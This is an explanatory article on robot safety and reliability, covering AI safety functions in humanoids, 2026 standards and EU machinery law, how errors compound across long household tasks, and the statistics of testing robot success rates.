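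A network can miss a child while every component is working, so the safety function can fail even though a hardware test would find nothing broken. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift truck with an AI emergency brake. The system doesn't recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, so the brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

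Suppose a learned detector misses one person in 1,000, and people approach the robot ten times an hour. If each miss counted as a dangerous failure, the rate would be 0.01 per hour, or 10,000 times the upper limit for level d. To stay within that limit, the detector could miss at most one person in ten million, and testers would need tens of millions of encounters to demonstrate it. Repeated checks may detect a person the first check missed, but not if something like a blanket hides the person every time.

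A manufacturer therefore has good reason to use a simpler device as the last line of protection. A laser scanner can stop the robot when anything enters a marked zone, without having to recognise a child. It will also stop the robot for a teddy bear, so there will be more needless stops. The learned detector can still make the robot slow down earlier or choose a wider route, but the risk assessment need not rely on it for the final stop.

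The simple approach works less well for robots that have to touch things. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, explained why in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025). Mobile warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid is useful because it can handle objects. A scanner that can't tell a hand from a box would stop the robot every time it reached for the box. Wise said no humanoid was yet safe enough to share a space with people, even if they never touched the same object.

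Chip companies propose giving the safety system more information. Nvidia's Amit Goel told Mint in mid-2026 that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often. This could reduce needless stops, as long as the safety system stays independent of the task model.

Standards for AI in safety functions are still at an early stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI methods by whether existing safety standards can cover them fully, only with extra measures, or not at all. Agility will have its software assessed against this report as well as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, according to Humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation, and NVIDIA says it is contributing.

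### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but a humanoid on two legs would fall, because it has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. Neura Robotics makes a two-legged model that weighs 176 pounds (about 80 kg), and Mint reports that some humanoids approach 200 pounds.

If the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 630 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from 13 m. The same robot walking at 0.5 metres per second has only 10 joules of kinetic energy, so a speed limit does little to reduce the danger of a fall. A tall robot that starts to topple can reach the floor in about a second, which would give a child little time to get out of the way.

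Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest before cutting it, and a category 2 stop leaves it on. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility's humanoid, Digit, has a category 1 stop and a safety controller that meets level d. A category 1 stop keeps a two-legged robot from falling only if the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power, such as kneeling or sitting.

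Until the robot reaches that posture, its battery, joints, balance sensors and balance software are all part of the safety function, and a dangerous failure in any of them counts towards the hourly rate. On a robot like Figure's, where a neural network runs the fastest layer of movement control, that network would have to work correctly during the emergency stop. The manufacturer would then again face the problem of certifying a learned model, even if a simple scanner triggered the stop.

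Some manufacturers try to make the fall less harmful. Neura's founder, David Reger, told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and otherwise collapses onto itself. This should shrink the area where it can hit someone, although a child holding on to its leg would still be underneath. Dexmate instead puts its robots on wheeled bases with the battery low down, which removes most of the hazard but leaves them unable to climb stairs or cross rough ground.

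The humanoid accidents that made news in 2026 were mostly kicks and uncontrolled movements rather than falls. At a show in China's Xinjiang region, a robot performing martial arts kicked a small child in the stomach. Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) says the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and that local media reported no serious injury. Mint also mentions a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant.

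In September, a robot in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026). He avoided a second kick and was unhurt. If the stop button was on that remote, the first kick also left him unable to use it. Adevărul also describes a robot in a shop in Saratov, Russia, that made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. It is unclear from the footage whether that robot was acting autonomously, following a programmed routine or being controlled remotely.

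Humanoid manufacturers told Mint they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by their robots. This is weak evidence of safety, because none of these reports includes the number of hours humanoids have spent near people, which is needed to calculate an hourly rate. Some of the robots doing regular work, including Agility's at a car-parts factory, also work inside a cage.

### Standards and law at the end of 2026

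Existing standards don't fully cover humanoid robots. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, while ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it under the title *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* as a committee draft under consultation. The next steps are wider comment and voting, then final approval, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for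 Advancing Automation, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028.

Even once published, the draft won't apply to the tea robot, because it excludes homes and any workplace open to the public. ISO 13482 is a closer fit, but the edition in force dates from 2014. The consultation on its replacement, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), closed in November 2024, and a 2026 listing still marks the new edition as unpublished.

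China has moved faster with a different kind of standard. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They advise a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and require at least 90% success when one arm grasps rigid objects, or 85% for soft or fragile ones. The grasping figures are targets for useful work, not limits on how often a robot may hurt someone. The speed limit reduces the force of a collision, but a robot can fall just as hard from a standstill.

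The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets legal requirements for health and safety, and manufacturers commonly use technical standards to show that they meet them. Machines with AI safety components were also due to come under the detailed rules of the AI Act, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission must now write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

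Social Europe calls the interval a "two-year limbo" because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific duties for now. EUROGIP notes that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full and that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. Both are right, since a robot whose AI brake fails to recognise people would break the general requirements, but machinery law won't contain the AI Act's specific duties on matters such as training data until the Commission acts.

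The regulation also requires an independent body to assess certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. In a *Joint industry position*, manufacturers asked the Commission to postpone that assessment by at least 24 months. EUROGIP's account of the Omnibus mentions no such delay.

The new rules may also affect models that nobody intended as safeguards. The legal text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) counts an AI system as a safety component under the AI Act if its failure would endanger health and safety. Read literally, this could include the task model for carrying the hot tea, even though its purpose is to serve drinks. Whether the same reading will apply to machinery depends largely on what the Commission writes by 2028.

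### Targets for failures that nobody has seen

People can check whether a manufacturer has met a numerical target, such as fewer than 0.01 injuries per robot per year. If the manufacturer promises only a "safe" robot, it can defend that word after almost any accident. Engineers can also use the target to work out how much each safeguard has to contribute and how the harm grows with the fleet. Novanta, whose staff are helping to write ISO 25785-1, says the group wants to define safety outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers, an approach that requires measurable outcomes.

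The objection is that nobody can know in advance how often a learned model will fail in new ways. Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate because they have tested thousands of relays, which wear out in familiar ways. A learned model's failures depend on the situations it encounters, and both the homes and the model may change after the test. Identical copies can also fail together. The tea calculation gives 146 injuries a year for a thousand robots, but a faulty update sent to all of them could cause that many in a week.

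Koetsier (2026) similarly argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that demonstrations show a robot in ideal conditions and reveal nothing about the rare, confusing situations that determine whether it is safe. He cites Erikk Cass of the company iMerit, who argues that manufacturers should prove that they learn from every failure. Learning from failures would make robots safer for later households, but it doesn't establish how often a robot will fail in the first households that use it.

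The objection is convincing against treating 0.146 as a forecast, but weaker against using 0.01 as a limit, because a designer can meet a limit without knowing how often the model fails. In the worst case, the robot spills all 7,300 drinks it serves in a year. If a locking lid and cooler tea reduce the chance of injury to 1 in 100,000 per spill, the robot would cause 0.073 injuries a year with no other safeguard. Adding safeguards that miss 10% of failures would reduce that to 0.0073, within the limit. The estimate now depends on the lid and the tea's temperature, which a laboratory can test, and on a miss rate that must stay at 10% or lower in unfamiliar situations.

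A physical guard can't contain a falling humanoid robot. Its designer can reduce the danger by making it lighter or putting it on wheels, and its owner can keep people out of reach. Without these measures, the rate of harm depends on how often the robot loses its balance near someone. Nobody yet has enough experience with learned controllers in ordinary homes to estimate how often that happens.

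## Calculating how errors build up over a task

The injury estimate for the tea robot started from the share of deliveries that end in a spill. That share depends on how often each step fails and what the robot does after a failure. When each of the six steps succeeded 99% of the time, the whole delivery succeeded about 94% of the time, but many household jobs have more steps. Clearing a dinner table and loading the dishwasher could easily take 50 if each grasp, walk and placement counts as one.

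### The power law

In the simplest model, every step succeeds with the same probability p, failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing all N steps is then

task success = pᴺ

At 98% per step, a 50-step task succeeds only 36% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
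| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

The success rate each step needs is the Nth root of the target for the whole task, where N is the number of steps. A robot that must finish a 50-step task 99% of the time needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/50), or about 99.98%, on each step, which allows roughly one failure in 5,000 steps. When failures are rare, dividing the tolerable failure rate by the number of steps gives almost the same answer (1% ÷ 50 = 0.02%). Measured in nines, each step must be more reliable than the whole task by about log₁₀ N nines, which is 1.7 for 50 steps.

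By the same formula, a robot's chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69 ÷ (1 − p) steps, which is 35 steps at 98% and 69 steps at 99%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the 69-step figure for software agents, which are language models that carry out long computer tasks. They call the formula "only a baseline", because an agent can recover from an error and one step's outcome can affect the next.

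Real steps also differ in difficulty. The task's success rate is then the product of the steps' individual rates, and one unreliable step can cause most of the failures. If 49 steps each succeed 99.98% of the time and the last one succeeds 70% of the time, the task succeeds 69% of the time. Perfecting the other 49 steps would raise that rate by less than one percentage point.

### Noticing and repairing a failed step

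A robot that drops a fork can often pick it up again. Let d be the chance that the robot notices a failed step, and r the chance that it repairs a failure it has noticed. Each step then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × d × r

The first term covers steps that go right the first time, and the second covers failures that the robot notices and repairs. With p = 0.98, d = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the result is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.72 = 0.9944. The robot then completes a 50-step task 76% of the time, instead of 36% without repairs.

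| Failures noticed | Noticed failures repaired | Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% | 36% |
| 50% | 80% | 98.8% | 55% |
| 90% | 80% | 99.44% | 76% |
| 100% | 80% | 99.6% | 82% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.98% | 99% |

If a robot fails on 2% of steps, noticing 90% of its failures and repairing 80% of those helps as much as training it to fail on only 0.56% of steps. But to succeed at 99% of 50-step tasks, it would have to notice 99.5% of its failures and repair 99.5% of those. If it notices only 90%, even flawless repairs can't raise its success rate on these tasks above about 90%.

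The formula assumes that stages are independent and that a repair leaves no hidden damage. A worn gripper or a badly calibrated camera breaks the first assumption, because it affects every step and every repair. If the camera places objects 5 mm too far to the left, the robot misses the fork and misses it by the same 5 mm when it tries again.

Suppose a robot is well calibrated on half its days, with 99.9% success per step, and badly calibrated on the other half, with 96.1%. Its average success rate per step is still 98%. Without recovery, it completes 95% of 50-step tasks on good days and 14% on bad ones. The average completion rate of 54% is higher than the 36% that the power law predicts, because the failed steps are concentrated in tasks that would probably have failed anyway.

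Recovery then helps less than the formula suggests. If the robot still notices 90% of failures, but repairs 80% of them on good days and only 20% on bad days, it completes about 59% of its tasks overall. An engineer who measured repairs only on a well-calibrated robot would predict 76%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters to measure d and r when the robot is performing badly, which is when most failures happen.

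### Trying again

The simplest repair is to repeat the step. If attempts are independent and the robot always notices a failure, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In *From Dialogue to Execution*, Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026) applied this to a two-armed robot that makes smoothies by putting fruit into a blender, closing the lid and working the switch. A language model writes the plan as a behaviour tree, a branching list of actions with checks, retries and fallbacks. After each action, a vision-language model compares images taken before and after it to judge whether it worked. The robot tries each action up to three times before asking a person for help.

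In ten trials of each action, the robot worked the switch every time and closed the lid seven times. It put in a banana six times, a kiwi six times and a strawberry three times. If each attempt with a strawberry has a 30% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, in three attempts and 88% in six. Reaching 99% would take 13 attempts. At up to 20 seconds each, these could last more than four minutes.

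Suzuki and colleagues estimate that the whole task succeeds 34% of the time with two strawberries and 6% with six. With two strawberries, the success rate could not exceed 43% (0.66²) even if the robot did everything else perfectly. Because the plan lists every action, software can do this calculation before the robot starts and assign the steps likely to fail to a person.

The robot did complete the sequence, using replica fruit and an unpowered blender, but the 34% is an estimate, not a count of finished smoothies. Three successes in ten trials are also compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, which would put the chance of success within three attempts between 19% and 96%. Retries help less if failures cluster, as in a16z's example, and they don't help at all if the robot can always grasp 30% of strawberries and never the rest.

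How well retries work also depends on the check after each attempt. Suppose the check always passes successes but also wrongly passes 10% of failures. The robot will then sometimes continue as if the strawberry were in the blender when it is still on the table.

| Result after up to three attempts | Perfect check | Check that misses 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The strawberry is in the blender | 66% | 61% |
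| The robot asks for help | 34% | 25% |
| The robot carries on without the strawberry | 0% | 14% |

With the worse check, the robot reports success 75% of the time instead of 66% and asks for help less often, so its logs look better even though its work is worse. Even if the robot kept trying until the check passed, 19% of its "done" reports would be false, because each failed attempt gives the check another chance to be wrong.

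Suzuki and colleagues argue that a false "done" is worse than a false "failed". A false "failed" at most makes the robot use up its remaining attempts and call a person, but after a false "done", the robot continues from a situation the plan doesn't allow for, and nothing limits the consequences. They therefore recommend that the check report failure when the result is uncertain. They did not separately measure how often their check was wrong.

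Their argument holds only if repeating the action is harmless. A robot that fails to detect the strawberry may add a second one, and one that mistakes a full cup for an empty one may pour more tea into it. Software agents have the same problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated the original action in 53% of trials. A robot serving hot drinks should therefore check the cup before it retries a pour.

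### Errors that stay hidden

So far, we have treated each step as either a success or a failure, but some errors, like the crooked grip on the teacup, cause failure only later. A robot loading the dishwasher might wedge a glass against a plate and carry on for ten more steps before the rack jams. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe such cases with three states. A task is clean when nothing is wrong, contaminated when it contains an error that hasn't yet caused failure, and failed when the robot can no longer complete it.

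In their example, each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean task, and a contaminated task has a 5% chance of failing at each further step. Let c be the chance per step that the robot notices the error and puts it right. The shares of tasks in each state then change as follows:

clean after the step = 0.97 × clean + c × contaminated

contaminated after the step = 0.03 × clean + (0.95 − c) × contaminated

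failed after the step = failed + 0.05 × contaminated

Starting from a clean task, 100 steps lead to these results:

| Chance of correcting the error at each step | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 10% | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 25% | 58% | 6% | 36% |

Once a task is contaminated, the probability that the robot corrects the error before it causes failure is c ÷ (c + 0.05), which is 67% when c is 10% and 83% when c is 25%. So the speed of detection matters as well as the share of errors detected, but the formula with d and r leaves out speed. A tester may also count a contaminated task as a success, for instance when the dishwasher is full but a glass inside is cracked.

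The probabilities in this model are illustrative. The evidence that undetected errors persist comes mainly from software. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language models work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief. No response removed the error completely.

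A language model labelled these runs, and the paper reports no comparison between human annotators. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every run in which an agent corrected its mistake and succeeded. It therefore shows how failed runs go wrong but gives no estimate of c.

Another result they cite suggests that an error can also make the next step harder. A coding agent that used GPT-4, an older language model, eventually succeeded at 90.5% of its edits, but at only 57.2% after an edit had failed. Part of the gap probably exists because edits fail more often in difficult files. If the errors themselves cause part of it, the chance of failure rises after each one, and a single value of p can't describe the task.

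### Errors within a single movement

These calculations count a grasp as one step, but it consists of hundreds of small motor commands. Many robots learn these commands by imitation, from recordings of people guiding the arm. The recordings mostly show the hand close to a good path. If the robot's hand drifts a few millimetres off that path, its camera shows a view that the training data barely cover. The next command is then less reliable and may push the hand further away. Roboticists call this mismatch between training and use "covariate shift". *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a classic bottleneck for robot control models trained by imitation.

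A rough calculation shows how much drift can increase the number of bad commands. Suzuki and colleagues recorded their demonstrations at 30 frames a second and allowed 20 seconds for each action, which makes 600 commands at one per frame. If each command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the hand off the familiar path, about 6% of actions will contain such an error. If the policy always returns to the path immediately, an action contains 0.06 bad commands on average. If it never returns, every later command is bad too, and the average rises to about 18.

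With a small error rate ε and T commands, the average number of bad commands is therefore about εT in the best case and εT² ÷ 2 in the worst. Doubling the length of a movement doubles the errors of a policy that can recover from its mistakes and quadruples those of one that can't. Developers can reduce this buildup by recording demonstrations that start from mistakes, so that the policy also learns how to recover.

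They can also have the policy output a sequence of commands, called an action chunk, at each decision. With chunks of 50 commands, a 600-command movement needs only 12 decisions, so the policy has fewer chances to react badly to its own drift. But the robot executes each chunk for 1.7 seconds without using new camera images, and a cup can slip from its hand in that time. Longer chunks therefore suit steady movements among stationary objects, but shorter ones are better when objects move or contact is uncertain.

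*AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off when varying the size of a robot's movements. Its system guides household robots along lines drawn on a photograph. In simulation, the standard version turned in multiples of 45°, moved in 5 cm steps and completed 46.7% of long tasks. Restricting it to 90° turns and 10 cm steps shortened the sequences of movements but lowered completion to 42.3%. With finer turns and 2.5 cm steps, the robot followed the drawn path more closely but completed 45.6% of the tasks. *AnyUser* attributes this decrease from the standard version to longer sequences, which give errors more opportunity to build up, though a gap of 1.1 percentage points is small.

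### Where in a task failures occur

In long simulated tasks, which have routes with at least six corners, Yang and colleagues found that 17.3% of failures occurred in the first third of the route, 24.6% in the middle third and 58.1% in the final third. If the risk were the same at every step, the first third should have contained the most failures, because some attempts never reach the later parts.

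The next table compares their result with a constant risk that gives the same overall completion rate, 46.7%. The last column combines that rate with the observed shares to estimate how often robots that reach each third fail there.

| Part of the route | Share of failures at constant risk | Observed share of failures | Estimated risk of failing in this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 42% | 17% | 9% |
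| Middle third | 33% | 25% | 14% |
| Final third | 25% | 58% | 40% |

Someone who tested only the first third and assumed the risk stayed at 9% would predict that 75% of long tasks succeed. Yang and colleagues attribute the rise in risk to small errors in position and in interpreting the scene, which accumulate along the route. For example, a slightly wrong heading may go uncorrected until the robot's next turn. Some failures may also have started earlier and become visible only near the end.

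Despite this, the robots completed more long tasks than the power law predicts. Single steps succeeded 84.4% of the time, and a route with six corners has at least seven steps, so the power law predicts that the robots would complete at most 31% of these routes. They completed 46.7%, partly because a failed step doesn't always make the whole task fail. A robot that finds one stretch blocked moves on to the next, and evaluators still counted a task as complete if the robot strayed slightly from the line. The error bars in the paper's charts are simulated rather than measured, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

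Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Embodied First Exam* that failures often happen at the start of a task. They tested eight coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) on simulated robots and divided tasks into stages, such as opening a fridge, putting a tomato inside and closing the door. In the setting closest to real use, 264 tests had one stage at which agents failed most often, and it was the first stage in 65% of those tests.

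The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies record different moments. Yang and colleagues record where on the route a failure occurs. *Embodied First Exam* usually assigns a failure to the earliest mistake that the agent didn't correct, even if the attempt continued afterwards. The same attempt can therefore count as a late failure under the first method and an early one under the second. Wang, Wen and colleagues found both early errors and late failures in software runs. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the typical gap before the failure showed was 67% of the run.

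The first stage can also be hard. On tasks with several stages, the five weaker agents reached no stage in 44% to 64% of their failed attempts, compared with 27% to 36% for the three strongest. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with 31% expected by chance.

The stage where most agents fail isn't always the first. In one test, a robot has to catch a ball in a cup, throw it up and catch it again. All eight agents failed, seven of them at the second catch. An average success rate per stage would not show that a single stage stopped nearly every agent. Each agent had only one attempt per test, and language models assigned the stage labels, so the percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

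### How often robots recover

Du and colleagues provide the most direct data on recovery. They studied GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, as it controlled robot arms through numerical commands across 12 sets of manipulation tasks. With each action, the model generated a short-term aim, such as closing the gripper around an eraser. A second copy of the model then assessed from camera images whether the action had achieved that aim.

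The robots recovered from 38.9% of failed actions within the next ten actions, and from 57.7% by the end of the attempt. A recovery counted only if a later action visibly fixed the problem, for example by grasping an object again and lifting it. At least one action failed in 49.8% of successful attempts.

| Failed actions in the attempt | Attempts that succeeded | Prediction if one failure ruins the task |
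|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 100% |
| One or two | 40.3% | 0% |

The strict power law is wrong in both rows. Attempts often succeeded after a failed action, and a quarter of the attempts with no recorded failure still didn't complete the task. In those attempts, the robot may have performed each action correctly but followed a poor plan or run out of time, or the judging model may have missed a failure.

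The recovery formula comes closer. If 75.1% of attempts succeed when no action fails and the robot recovers from 57.7% of failures, about 43% should succeed after one failure and 25% after two. The observed 40.3% for one or two failures lies between those figures. This is only a rough check, because harder tasks probably involve more failed actions and have lower success rates for other reasons.

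In the formula, 57.7% corresponds to d × r, the chance that the robot both notices a failure and repairs it. A robot with that recovery rate and 98% success per step would complete a 50-step task about 65% of the time. Du and colleagues found that robots recovered less often from misalignment, such as holding a part at the wrong angle in front of its socket, than from failed grasps. The same model performed the actions and judged them, although its judgements agreed closely with human labels on a test set of 400 actions.

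*Embodied First Exam* shows how much an agent gains when it can undo its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of 391 simulated tasks when it couldn't undo its actions, and 53% when it could return to saved points in a task any number of times. Two-thirds of the successes with this option came in attempts that started from a saved point, which let the agent practise a difficult stage without repeating the earlier ones. A real robot can't restore a broken cup, so ordinary retries should help it less than this.

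The same experiment gives some evidence on whether repeated attempts are independent. In a fresh run on tests it had failed, GPT-6 Astra solved 19% of those where it had failed at a stage needing precision and 14% of those where it had failed at a coarser stage. Both figures are well below its overall success rate of 28%, which suggests that failures cluster in particular tasks. However, the system didn't tell the agent when it had succeeded in the fresh run, which may also have lowered the results.

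### When the power law misleads

The power law is most useful for rejecting a design early. If a robot succeeds at 98% of steps and cannot notice or repair failures, it will probably fail most 50-step tasks. The formula also works reasonably well when steps are similar, the robot starts each one afresh from a known position, and a failure ends the task. A packing machine that handles separate items in a fixed cell can come close to meeting these conditions.

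Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is a poor guide for a robot whose mistakes in one room affect its work in the next. Engineers can check whether the method applies by testing tasks of two lengths. If errors are independent, doubling the number of similar steps should square the success rate, so a robot that completes 80% of 25-step tasks should complete 64% of 50-step tasks. If it completes only 45%, errors are probably building up or something is changing as it works, such as a motor heating up. If it completes 75%, it is probably repairing some failures, or its failures are concentrated in a few bad runs. Engineers need logs of individual attempts to distinguish these explanations, because the overall success rate is not enough.

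The power law is also a misleading guide to what developers should improve, because it makes every step look equally important. The smoothie robot needs better strawberry grasps, while the cleaning robot from *AnyUser* needs to correct its position along the way. A third robot might gain most from a better check after each step.

Dangerous failures need a separate calculation. If each step has a small probability h of a dangerous failure, the chance of at least one during the task is

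1 − (1 − h)ᴺ, or about N × h

The recovery formula doesn't reduce this figure, because picking up a dropped cup doesn't undo a scald. Retries can even increase the figure. A robot that grasps successfully 30% of the time and is allowed three attempts will make 2.2 attempts on average. If each attempt to lift a cup of hot tea carries the same risk of spilling it on someone, allowing three attempts instead of one raises the success rate from 30% to 66% but more than doubles the expected number of injuries.

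## Testing whether a robot meets its target

The calculations for injuries and long tasks all start from failure rates, which someone has to measure by watching a robot work. Small tests can mislead. A tea robot that fails one delivery in ten still has a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row, so 20 flawless deliveries don't rule out a failure rate that high.

### What a run without failures can prove

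If a robot fails with probability q on each attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A tester who has just seen n successes can ask how large q could be before such a run became implausible, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 successes, the result is 13.9%, which statisticians call the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The tester can reject any failure rate above 13.9%, but not one of 13%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate for the same 20 successes, equivalent to an upper bound of 16.8% on the failure rate. This bound is looser because it comes from a two-sided interval, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

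Solving for n gives the number of failure-free attempts needed to show that the failure rate is below q:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q), or about 3 ÷ q

One failure during the test makes the evidence weaker. The tester must then add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none, and find where the total falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ + n × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

After 20 attempts with one failure, the upper bound rises from 13.9% to 21.6%. Showing a given success rate takes almost 60% more attempts.

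| Success rate to show | Attempts needed with no failure | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

A tea robot that makes 20 deliveries a day would need to run for 15 days without a failure to show 99% reliability, 150 days to show 99.9% and about four years to show 99.99%.

Good robots can also fail these tests. A robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. If the tester plans 473 attempts and allows one failure, the 99.9% robot passes 92% of the time. The tester has to choose between the two plans in advance. If a tester plans 299 attempts, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, a robot that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead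 of 5%.

### Intervals around a success rate

When a robot fails several times, testers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. A common choice is the Wilson interval. With an observed success rate p, n attempts and z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)

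The first three rows below are Wilson intervals from two robotics papers, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) and *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026). The last two come from NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, which uses the slightly more conservative Clopper–Pearson method.

| Observed result | 95% interval |
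|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 25 of 30 | 66.4% to 92.7% |
| 90% of 70 | 80.5% to 95.9% |
| 90% of 1,030 | 88.0% to 91.8% |

*RoboLab* (2026), which presents a set of simulated tests for robots, uses a simpler approximation. It puts the uncertainty after ten attempts at about 30 percentage points either way near 50% success, and 19 points near 90%. The approximation breaks down near 90%, where the upper limit would be 109%. The Wilson interval for nine successes in ten attempts is 60% to 98%.

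*Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that treats every success rate as equally likely before the test, then updates that assumption with the results. After s successes in n attempts, the true rate has a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. For 20 successes in 20 attempts, there is a 5% probability that the failure rate exceeds 13.3%, close to the 13.9% from the other method. A tester with good evidence from an earlier version of the robot could start from a different assumption but would need to justify it.

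Comparing two robots takes more attempts than most laboratories make. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 attempts per robot, for a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same problem affects comparisons between objects. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), a robot using one control method succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with a small purple garment, 7 of 10 with a large pink one and 4 of 10 with a medium red one. The red garment may not be harder than the purple one, because a gap that large would appear in about one comparison in six even if they were equally difficult.

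### When attempts are not independent

These formulas count every attempt as new evidence. *Physical AI* warns that attempts may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. If a tester makes m attempts in each session and the outcomes within a session have a correlation of ρ, then n attempts carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ten sessions of 30 attempts and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 attempts are worth about 77. The tester would learn more from 30 sessions of ten, which are worth about 158.

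The same reasoning applies to objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how researchers test them, argues that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. If a tea robot reliably handles 20 unfamiliar cups over 1,000 attempts, 50 with each cup, it could still fail with up to 14% of the cups in other people's kitchens.

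Averages over different tasks can also mislead. *Memory Without Curation* pools results from several tasks into one distribution and acknowledges that this treats their outcomes as interchangeable. A robot that always delivers tea but always fails to open the fridge has an average success rate of 50% over the two tasks, which is not its success rate on either one.

### A procedure for the tea robot

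A test that a buyer can rely on needs decisions before the first attempt as well as careful counting afterwards.

1. Fix the operating conditions. The tester lists the rooms, cups, lighting, instructions and people for which the result should hold, and records the software version.
2. Define success in advance. In tests of a robot making espresso, *π*0.6* (2025) required every step within 200 seconds, with no spilled coffee and no dropped filter holder. A time limit can change the result considerably. When the same group had robots assemble boxes within 600 seconds, most failures occurred because time ran out.
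3. Log every intervention, including remote rescues. The log should also include near misses, which Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, says existing benchmarks rarely treat as a central outcome, along with the average time between interventions.
4. Randomise the starting conditions. A random draw should set the positions of the cup, the armchair and the obstacles, because a person resetting the room may drift towards layouts that the robot handles well. When comparing two versions, the person scoring them should not know which one is running.
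5. Set a stopping rule. The tester either fixes the number of attempts or adopts a sequential rule. Stopping after a lucky streak makes the robot look better than it is.
6. Report the counts and an interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends about 100 real attempts for each rate, enough to keep the interval within ten points either way. It notes that one comparison of robots across seven institutions made thousands of attempts but reported neither intervals nor the number of attempts for each model.
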